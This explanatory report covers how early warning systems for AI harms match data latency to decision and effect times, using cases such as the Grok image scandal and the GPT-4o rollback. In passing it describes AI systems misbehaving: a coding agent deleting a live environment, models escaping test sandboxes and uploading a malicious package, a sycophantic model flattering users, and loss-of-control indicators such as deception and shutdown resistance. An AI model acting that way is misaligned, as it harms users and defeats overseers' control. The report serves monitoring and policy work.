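# Early warning of AI harms: matching the speed of the data to the speed of decisions

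## What an early warning system for AI harms is

An early warning system for AI harms is a set of data sources, people and agreed procedures through which someone with the power to act learns of a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) early enough to prevent most of it. The harm might be a coding agent that deletes a company's files, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm, or a hiring tool that rejects the same applicants at hundreds of firms. The person who acts might work for the developer, a regulator or a government minister. For decades, governments have run similar systems for floods, storms, epidemics and military attacks, and most of the vocabulary comes from those systems.

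### The warning chain

*Early warning system*, by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements that such a system may include: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. UNDRR adds that a failure in one element can cause the whole system to fail. For questions of timing, it is more useful to divide the process into six links: event, observation, record, alarm, decision and effect. A person or an instrument observes an event, and the observation enters a record that others can consult. When the record crosses a threshold, a person or a program raises an alarm. Somebody then decides what to do, and after a while the decision takes effect.

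A flood warning system might use a gauge on a river above a small town. In this invented example, rain in the hills makes the river rise from midnight, and the water will reach the first houses at eight in the morning. The gauge measures the level every fifteen minutes and sends each reading to a database. After two high readings in a row, software calls the mayor at half past midnight, and the mayor orders an evacuation at one o'clock. The evacuation takes three hours, so everyone is out by four.

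If the sensor works as before but the database takes in its readings in a single batch at six in the morning, the phone doesn't ring until six. The mayor gives the order at half past six, and the last residents leave at half past nine, an hour and a half after the water arrives. A more accurate sensor would not help, and even if the mayor gave the order at six, the streets would not be clear until nine, an hour after the water arrives.

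A *signal* is a quantity or event that someone observes regularly because it may show that a harm is approaching or under way, such as the height of the river in this example. *Cadence* is how often new values of the signal appear. *Latency* is the time from an event to the moment the decision-maker can see it in the data, which is half an hour in the working system and six hours in the broken one. Latency can be long even when the cadence is fast, as when a sensor takes a reading every second but the readings wait for a morning batch. *Decision time* is the time from when the decision-maker sees the signal to the decision (half an hour), and *effect time* is the time from the decision to its effect on the harm (three hours). The *warning window* is the time from the first detectable sign of a harm to the point where acting no longer prevents most of it. In the example, this is the eight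 hours between the first rise and the first flooded house. Latency, decision time and effect time must together fit inside that window, but with the morning batch they total nine and a half hours.

A fast signal is no use if it is wrong. *Noise* is variation that does not reflect a change in the underlying risk, such as a rise in a river gauge's reading caused by the wake of a passing boat. *Manipulability* is how easily someone with an interest in the outcome can move or hide the signal. An AI developer may profit from a good safety score, whereas hardly anyone gains from a false reading on a river gauge. *Precision* is the share of alarms that turn out to be real. If a flood siren sounds ten times and a flood follows four of those alarms, precision is 40 per cent, and many residents will have stopped responding by the tenth. Raising the alert level would reduce false alarms, but the system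 would then miss some floods.

Interpreting counts of AI harms requires two more concepts. *Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which a given harm could occur, such as conversations held or miles driven. Fifty bad outcomes in a million conversations is a thousand times the rate of fifty in a billion. *Nowcasting* is estimating the current value of a series before all the latest reports have arrived, as a health department does with this week's flu cases. A *trigger* is a signal level, agreed in advance, at which a named person must take a specified step. For example, the mayor must order an evacuation when the river reaches three metres. Agreeing on the level before a flood is meant to shorten decision time, because officials don't have to debate it during one.

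### Hazards, near misses, incidents and harms

People who collect data on AI failures have used the words "incident" and "hazard" loosely. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

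Suppose a hospital chatbot sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The flaw is a hazard. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident, and the illness is the harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Separating the two is useful for early warning because a near miss has a date and a place and can be counted, whereas a flaw can sit in a working system for months without appearing in any record.

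### Sudden and slow harms

The OECD definition includes the phrase "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one. Some AI harms happen in an afternoon and others build up over years, and the same warning system will rarely catch both.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes a case from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live environment, and the service went down for 13 hours. Almost no time passed between the agent's first wrong step and the damage, so a useful warning would have had to come from something earlier, such as a near miss with a similar agent or a test in which the agent took the same drastic shortcut.

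Slow harms leave plenty of time to respond but are much harder to see. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) give the example of a few AI systems that screen job applications for many companies. Any bias in them repeats across the labour market, even though each rejection looks ordinary. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, participants in the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) raised the risk of widespread, irreversible addiction to a technology for which no single organisation is responsible. Deciding how to respond is then as much a problem as getting the data, because no one has the job of responding. The participants proposed setting warning signs and thresholds in advance, so that people do not get used to each small worsening.

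A harm that sounds sudden may also develop slowly. "Loss of control" means a state in which the human operators of an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a report for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly expect it to emerge gradually. Expert interviews conducted by Bollinger and colleagues give part of the reason. As agents prove useful, operators check their output less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This is a reason to monitor the operators as well as the AI system.

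### Where the idea came from

The most elaborate model is the intelligence services' method of "indications and warning", which grew out of the shock of Pearl Harbor and the early Cold War. Sayle's *The Next War* traces it to 1948, when British analysts gave the Americans a checklist of signs that the Soviet Union might be preparing to move in Germany. American officials expanded the list to 112 indicators, and the British cut it to 81. In 1950 the United States set up a Watch Committee to review such signs across agencies, although some diplomats worried that a list would make the watching mechanical.

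*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a secret article by Patton that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released in 1995, explains how the lists worked. An *indicator* is a major step that the adversary must take before it is ready to fight. An *indication* is evidence that the adversary is taking that step. Analysts sorted the indicators by how close they were to the start of a war, from long-range actions such as building up a military capability to steps taken immediately before an attack. For example, embassy staff in Moscow might notice that subway stations were closed and fire engines were missing from their usual places, which together could support a suspicion that civil defence preparations had begun.

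The procedure ran on a weekly cycle, with a draft agenda on Monday, a meeting on Wednesday and a printed report on Friday. It could move much faster in a crisis. Patton records that conclusions occasionally reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned, and he credits the slow weekly routine, which had trained the agencies to settle their disagreements. They needed this speed because warning times were expected to shrink. An American estimate from 1954, quoted by Sayle, put the likely warning of a full-scale Soviet attack at 30 days to six months if the Soviets mobilised first. According to the same estimate, by 1957 there might be only a few hours' warning, or none beyond what radar could give.

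Grabo (2002) argues in *Anticipating Surprise* that a warning exists only once the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning. She wrote the book in the early 1970s, after more than two decades of warning work, and her main example is Korea. American intelligence detected Chinese troops there around 26 October 1950, and on 15 November an interagency committee reached a judgment that gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. When the offensive came on 26 November, nobody had halted the advance of the American and allied forces towards the Chinese border or prepared defences. Grabo was defending her own profession, and she concedes that the warning could have been more forceful. Still, by her dates, policymakers had about ten days after the committee's judgment in which they could have decided to act but did not.

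Grabo also points out that new indications often become scarce in the last days before a surprise attack, because the preparations are complete. An analyst who reads only the latest reports may conclude that the danger is passing, and any system built around fresh data may mislead its users in the same way.

Public health offers a different model, and it fits AI harms better in one respect, because an epidemic involves no enemy plans that a spy could uncover. Doctors and laboratories report cases of listed diseases, and epidemiologists look for counts above the usual level for the season. The reports come in over days or weeks, so health agencies regularly use nowcasting to estimate current case counts before all the reports arrive.

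Neither model transfers fully to AI. The war lists depended on knowing what an attack requires, such as fuel and reservists. Disease surveillance depends on a diagnosis that doctors broadly agree on. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no confirmed case of loss of control against which to check a list of signs.

### First uses for AI

Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) was one of the first systematic attempts to draw up such a list for AI. They had presented an earlier version at a workshop as *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), named after the birds miners once used to detect bad air. They criticized existing forecasts because surveys of experts produce dates, on which the experts disagree widely, but no guidance on what to watch in the meantime.

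The method has three steps. Researchers first choose an event of concern and ask experts from several disciplines which milestones lie on the way to it. The experts then draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that everything later must pass through.

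As a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for canaries for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly an AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They drew milestones from interviews in which 25 experts had named the main limits of current machine learning. From these they identified three canaries: representations that separate the elements of a scene or sentence so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that are not directly visible, such as number or intention.

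The authors drew the graph without the group of experts that the method calls for, and they describe it as far from definitive. A bigger difficulty for early warning is that these canaries are capabilities, so someone still has to choose a test that would show when a model has one. The authors preferred a low bar for naming canaries because they reasoned that unnecessary monitoring does less harm than missing a transformation. They also acknowledged that the method assumes a lag between the canary and what follows. If one advance unlocks the next within weeks, there may not be enough time to deliberate.

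Canaries concern what AI will be able to do, while a later line of work concerns what deployed AI is already doing. Stein and colleagues argued that governments should monitor AI systems after release, because tests before release cannot fully predict what happens when people use them. They wanted three kinds of information: which businesses and sectors build AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Their precedent was drug safety, where the US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' individual observations with data on whole populations, and can respond by requiring a new warning label or removing a drug from the market. They wrote that such monitoring has been at least partly effective in other industries, and more effective where a report leads to a set follow-up.

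Other proposals start from the same weak link between finding a problem and acting on it. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee asked Congress to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, as a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. The bureau would sort the reports and pass them to those who can prepare defences. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) built on that design and borrowed from the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He notes that the bureau has no mandate to require AI incident reports, so his scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

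Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have now applied the intelligence method to AI. They kept the distinction between indicators and indications and listed seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, along with a scale of warning levels. Unlike Patton's indicators, the seven have no order in time, so seeing one gives little idea of how much time remains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied the method to several incidents in which advanced models had broken out of their set boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation.

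### Five signals

Five kinds of signal could feed an early warning system for AI. They run, roughly, from the causes of harm to its consequences.

- Compute and investment statistics track the chips, data centres and money that go into building AI.
- Evaluation results come from *evaluations*, structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do.
- *Usage telemetry* consists of records of how people and firms use deployed AI systems, from developers' logs to public download counts.
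- Incident reports are accounts of harms and near misses that someone has submitted to a company, a regulator or a public database, or that a database's editors have gathered from the news.
- Online chatter is what people post about AI systems on social media and forums, including transcripts of conversations that alarmed them.

Early data on AI harms tend to be worse than data that arrive later. A new data centre may be visible long before anyone trains a model in it, but nobody can tell from the building whether the model will help with fraud or with homework. Evaluations come closer to the harm, but according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware, benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. A well-investigated incident report identifies the system, the failure and the victim,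 but it comes after the harm has happened. Chatter can appear within minutes of an event, but it is mixed with jokes, errors and advertising. Bollinger and colleagues, who favour building a monitoring service on open sources, conclude that such sources cannot on their own detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most informative traces are in companies' private logs.

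Cremer and Whittlestone write that policymakers have difficulty foreseeing a technology's effects before it is deployed, but may be too late to shape them afterward. Mehta accepts this trade-off and proposes using slow and fast data for different purposes. The normal level of safeguards at an AI company would be based on averages over the previous weeks or months, but safeguards would tighten immediately if a single test result crossed a danger threshold declared beforehand.

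## Listing the decisions and timing each one

A team should design an early warning system around the decisions it will serve, because those decisions determine how late the data can be. A team that starts from the data it already has may build charts that nobody has to act on. For each decision, the team should write down who makes it, what proof that person needs, whether the step is reversible, and the consequences of a false alarm or a missed alarm. It should then estimate the decision time and the effect time. Subtracting both from the warning window gives the longest latency the data can have. If a harm does most of its damage within 30 days, and the decision takes ten days and another five to take effect, a signal with a latency of more than 15 days is too late for that decision.

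Dated cases are the best guide to how long decisions take. Outsiders rarely know when a decision-maker first saw a signal, although legal deadlines for reporting incidents sometimes narrow it down. The first letter to the company is often the earliest dated proof that the decision-maker had seen the signal. They may have seen it earlier, so counting from that letter gives a minimum decision time.

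*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, sorts responses by the type of harm. It recommends prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for effects that build up slowly. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release and thresholds set in advance. Many governments could not yet do this. Of the 24 countries assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

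### Hours to days

The companies that run the models can decide fastest because they need nobody's permission. An engineer, or a program with a preset limit, can stop a test run within minutes. An unexplained connection to the internet is reason enough to stop, since a false alarm wastes only some computing time and the team can restart the run. Missing a real alarm can do far more harm. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes models that broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them during tests. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software.

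Blocking accounts can take longer, because someone has to work out which ones belong to the same operation. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described hackers who used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. The company noticed them in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days mapping the operation, and banned accounts as it found them. Attackers can keep using the model through any account the developer misses. The developer can reopen an account it closed by mistake, though the customer may have lost days of work.

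OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented rollback. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had concluded by late Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Latency was therefore about two days, decision time was less than one day, and effect time was about one day. If the alarm had been false, users would have gone without the update briefly.

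### Days to weeks

Senior managers at a developer can hold back a new model or withdraw one already on sale. A failed or ambiguous test may be enough to justify a hold, since the company can still release the model later, though after a false alarm it loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market. Releasing a model can be irreversible, because a developer that has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because its measured results and a trial with users looked good.

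Some holds take effect without an alarm. Gangwar reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, which gives any signal with a latency of less than two weeks time to arrive.

Governments can also move within days, as several did in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. According to Michigan Public (2026), the researcher Kolina Koltai had noted in May 2025 that Grok would produce sexually explicit images in response to requests such as "take off her clothes". Such requests spread rapidly at the end of December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.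 A more conservative review by The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On the Center's figures, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more images, and later decisions could not recall those that people had already copied.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. According to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report images, and the regulator found the replies insufficient. It blocked Grok on 11 January, eight days after its first notice, and called the block "a reasonable precautionary measure" while the legal process continued. Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. According to Marketing-Interactive, the legal basis for Indonesia's block was a 2020 ministerial regulation on the duties of online platforms.

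In Britain, the online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom took seven days to open that investigation, almost the same time as the eight days Malaysia's regulator took to impose a block over the same public scandal. The investigation did not reach the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law until October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The outcomes differed because of the regulators' powers and the proof each power requires, and faster data would have done little to narrow the difference.

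The Malaysian order took effect the same day, but only for users in Malaysia, so people elsewhere could still make images of Malaysians. On 14 January X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning. The blocks may have prompted X's change, but British and European regulators were also pressing the company that week, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone.

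If the alarm had been false, lawful users in Malaysia would have lost a chatbot for 12 days. The earlier delay of at least seven months between Koltai's observation and Malaysia's first notice was more serious.

### Weeks to months

Regulators can demand information quickly, as when Ofcom gave X only four days to reply, but formal investigations usually take longer to open. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all its documents on Grok until the end of 2026. *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (The Brussels Times) describes the order as preventive. The Commission opened a formal investigation 18 days later (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case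 still had no outcome on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

Finishing a case can take years. The Commission opened an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. It accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). The same procedure now covers ChatGPT directly, because the Commission added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

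A regulator needs only reasonable suspicion to open a case and can close it without a finding, but it needs much more to impose a penalty. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Even then, the company may not pay. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October from the director of Ofcom's online safety work to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines totalling over £7 million against 11 providers. Two of the providers had paid fines totalling £135,000. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily than the small foreign sites that Ofcom has mostly pursued so far.

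An unnecessary investigation occupies officials and company lawyers for months. It can also strain relations with the United States, which Vergnolle describes as putting intense pressure on Europe to enforce the DSA less. A missed alarm lets the harm continue under a regime that appears to be working. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A regulator that relied on those reports would have had no reason to open a case.

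The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can lift a restriction, but the provider may have lost its European customers by then. There is no completed case from which to estimate how long a decision takes, but a restriction that requires a technical evaluation and a hearing for the provider would probably take months.

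Developers also make decisions on this scale. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The delay was for at least six weeks, and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

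Anthropic did not have to prove anything to a court or regulator. Amodei says only that the company decided "recently", so outsiders cannot calculate the decision time. They learned of the delay at the end of the month in which training was due to start. Anthropic can resume at any time but cannot recover the weeks of delay, which Amodei considers a substantial loss because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The benefit may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If a delay was necessary and Anthropic did not make it, the company could end up with a more powerful model that it could not trust or protect from theft.

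### Years

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the treelike creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The timeline of the EU's AI Act partly supports the comparison. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they added the rules on general-purpose models partway through. The Commission also asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the Act's technical standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

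Amending an existing law can be faster. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, 11 months after regulators first wrote to X about Grok. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was the best response when authorities had not vigorously enforced existing rules.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Even if Congress had passed it that month, those measures would have begun in mid-2028. Treaties take longer. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without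 committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

Legislators need a majority more than proof, though a lasting pattern of harm helps them win votes. Repealing a mistaken law means repeating much of the same process, and companies must pay to comply with it in the meantime. A missing law hinders every faster decision that would have depended on it. Indonesia could block Grok within days because a minister had signed a suitable regulation in 2020. Ofcom, by contrast, had to explain in an update of 3 February that the Online Safety Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots.

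### Reversibility and the standard of proof

A decision-maker should take a step when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that the step would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the step, this means acting when *p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. The precision of similar past alarms provides an estimate of *p*.

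In an invented example, switching off an image tool for a week would cost £1 million in lost use and, if the alarm is real, prevent £20 million of harm. The step is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. Withdrawing the tool for good might cost £15 million, which would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 75 per cent. Decision-makers can take a cheap, reversible step on a noisier signal because the step's cost stops growing once better data show that the alarm was false.

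The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its estimate of the Grok images on 22 January, 11 days after Malaysia blocked Grok. Malaysia had acted on reports of abuse and on X's unsatisfactory replies. The Center's estimate differed from The New York Times' by more than a million images, but either would have justified a temporary block.

British law makes little allowance for whether a decision can be reversed. Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order that blocks a site or cuts off its payments, but it must first show that the provider is probably breaking the law. Griffiths writes that this requires evidence similar to that needed for a full order. He suggests that grounds for suspicion should be enough when a case is urgent and the public faces serious harm. Because going to court would still be slow, he also raises the possibility of letting Ofcom require interim action itself.

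One objection is that "temporary" measures often last. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In the invented example, if all the harm would have come in the first week but the tool stays off for a year, the cost reaches £52 million, more than the step could save even if the alarm were certain to be real. Other drawbacks are easy to overlook. A block cuts off lawful users, a government that needs little proof to act may use that power against its critics, and a developer that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

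The Philippines lifted its block on Grok after five days, Malaysia after 12 and Indonesia after 22. The blocks may have ended too soon. Malaysia restored access after X confirmed that it had added safeguards, but the regulator did not specify what they were, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The News International, citing Reuters, later described findings that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

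A temporary step should therefore have an end date from the start, and renewing it should require stronger evidence than imposing it did. The end date can be based on how long the better data will take to arrive. If a reliable count will take three weeks, the first order should last about three weeks.

### Decision times and effect times

Entries without a named case are rough estimates.

| Decision | Who decides | Decision time | Effect time |
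|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a test run | Engineer or automatic limit | Seconds to hours | Immediate |
| Block accounts | Developer | Hours to days; ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign | Immediate, until the attackers open new accounts |
| Roll back an update | Developer | Less than a day (GPT-4o) | About a day (GPT-4o) |
| Hold a release | Developer's managers | Days to weeks | Immediate for the model held back |
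| Block a service in one country | Regulator or ministry | 8 days (Malaysia, Grok) | Same day, within that country |
| Demand information | Regulator | Days | 4 days for a reply (Ofcom, Grok); no direct effect on the harm |
| Open a formal investigation | Regulator | 7 days (Ofcom, Grok); 18 days (European Commission, Grok) | No direct effect, though the company may change course |
| Complete a formal investigation | Regulator | More than 9 months (Ofcom, Grok); 2 years (European Commission's earlier X case) | 7 months from fine to accepted remedies (earlier X case) |
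| Restrict a model's access to the EU market | European Commission | Probably months; no completed case | Days to weeks |
| Delay training | Developer's managers | Not public (Anthropic) | Immediate for training; months for any released model |
| Amend a law | Legislators | Within 11 months, including effect time (EU nudification ban) | Included in the 11 months |
| Pass a new law | Legislators | About 3 years (EU AI Act) | 6 months to 2 years (EU AI Act); 18 months for most measures (draft SAFE AI Act) |
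| Agree a treaty | Governments | 13 years before drafting began (autonomous weapons) | Years after signature |

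## Measuring how late, noisy and manipulable a signal is

Once a team has timed a decision, it can work out whether a given signal will arrive soon enough to inform it. A signal is in time only if

latency + decision time + effect time < warning window,

where the clock starts at the first detectable sign of the harm.

### The four parts of latency

Latency is usually the hardest term to estimate, because it has four parts and different people often control each one. Someone has to observe the event, record it where others can consult it, and check the record, which then waits for the next publication. If records become ready evenly over time, the average wait is half the publication interval and the longest is the full interval.

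Suppose that a regulator publishes a quarterly count of frauds committed with cloned voices. In this invented example, victims take ten days to notice a fraud, their banks take five days to record it, and the regulator takes 15 days to check the record. The decision is whether to make banks delay large transfers. It takes ten days, and the banks need another five to comply. Counting a quarter as 90 days gives these totals:

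| Step | Average (days) | Worst (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 10 | 10 |
| Recording | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 15 | 15 |
| Waiting for publication | 45 | 90 |
| **Latency** | **75** | **120** |
| Decision time | 10 | 10 |
| Effect time | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **90** | **135** |

If the warning window is 120 days, the series looks fast enough on average, but one record in six arrives too late because it waits more than 75 days for publication. Monthly publication would solve the problem by cutting the longest total delay to 75 days.

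If the window is only 30 days, publishing more often is not enough, because the other steps take 45 days. The banks would also have to report suspicious transfers before victims noticed them, and the regulator would have to publish the figures before checking them. These changes would make the data noisier, but with weekly publication they would cut the total delay to at most 27 days.

Epidemiologists have long measured delays in this way. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), measures delays from when people are exposed to the disease, so that different data sources can be compared on equal terms. A shop may record a medicine sale immediately, whereas a clinic may not record a visit until hours after treating the patient. Either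 may then send its records to a central database only once a week.

An older CDC guide, *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* by German, Lee and colleagues, gives an example of a signal that came too late. Health officials typically learned of a case of *Shigella*, a bacterial infection of the gut, 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people.

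For slow harms, measuring something earlier in the chain of causes may be better than speeding up reports of the harm. German and colleagues give the example of lead poisoning, where a blood test can reveal a danger to a child who has no symptoms, and officials can then remove the source. For biased hiring tools, a list of the firms that have adopted them might similarly be more useful than a faster count of rejected applicants.

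### Reporting delays and nowcasting

A simple way to nowcast a series whose latest reports are still coming in is to divide the number of reports so far by the share that has normally arrived by that point. If people normally report 40 per cent of a month's events by the end of the month, 20 reports suggest about 50 events. An invented database might look like this on 31 March:

| Month | Reports so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated events |
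|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 95% | 40 |
| February | 33 | 75% | 44 |
| March | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The raw counts fall by almost half between January and March, while the estimates rise by a quarter. An official who looked only at the raw counts would conclude that the problem was going away. Reporting delays can cause the same error in software, and Buehler and colleagues list them among the things that weaken automatic detection.

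The March estimate is also the least certain. If each event has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the database by the end of the month, random variation alone gives the estimate a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about nine events. The true total could easily be anywhere from 33 to 67, so the rise since January may not be real.

Nowcasting assumes that people report events as quickly as they used to, which is least likely to be true in a crisis. Suppose 20 reports of March's events have arrived by the end of the month. If a scandal has led people to report faster, and those reports cover 80 per cent of the events, there were only 25 events. If a surge of cases has overwhelmed the staff who enter them, and the reports cover only 20 per cent, there were 100.

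Nowcasting estimates how many events will eventually be reported, using the shares of past reports that arrived within given delays. An AI incident database would ideally have separate shares for each kind of harm, but a new kind has no reporting history from which to calculate them. Nowcasting also cannot account for events that nobody will ever report, because the shares come from reports that eventually arrived.

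### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

*Sensitivity* is the share of real events that raise an alarm, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that do not. Precision depends on both of these and on how common real events are (the base rate).

Suppose a developer scans 100,000 accounts for fraud, and one in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster. The scan has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, so it flags 95 of the 100 fraudsters, along with 2 per cent of the 99,900 honest customers, or 1,998 people. Precision is therefore 95 out of 2,093, or about 4.5 per cent, which means the scan flags about 21 honest customers for every fraudster it catches.

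This falls just short of the 5 per cent needed to justify even the week-long shutdown of the invented image tool. Noise also slows decisions. If an analyst needs half an hour for each flagged account, checking them all would take one person about six months. A fast but imprecise signal can therefore add more to decision time than it cuts from latency.

Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would increase precision only to 4.8 per cent. Raising the specificity from 98 to 99.8 per cent would increase precision to 32 per cent. The developer could also use a two-stage alarm, scanning only accounts that had already aroused suspicion for some other reason. If one in 20 of those belonged to a fraudster, the original scan would have a precision of 71 per cent.

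For very rare events, low precision is hard to avoid. Buehler and colleagues expected the precision of systems for detecting bioterrorism to stay near zero as long as attacks remained extremely unlikely. They considered some false alarms a necessary part of the work, and noted that the same systems could find natural outbreaks. Moving the alarm threshold only trades precision against sensitivity, but a new type of data or a better algorithm can improve one without reducing the other.

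Precision is fairly easy to measure if staff record what they found after each alarm. Sensitivity is harder, because someone has to count the events that raised no alarm. Both CDC guides mention a technique called capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of cases by comparing two sources. Suppose database A contains 40 cases of some harm, database B contains 30, and 12 cases are in both. Database A holds 40 per cent of the cases in database B. If it also holds 40 per cent of all cases, the total is about 100. This works only if the databases are independent. If their editors read the same newspapers, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

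Until someone has made such an estimate, the absence of alarms is weak evidence of safety. Buehler and colleagues write that a system can credibly reassure people only if it has been shown to detect outbreaks of the kind and size in question.

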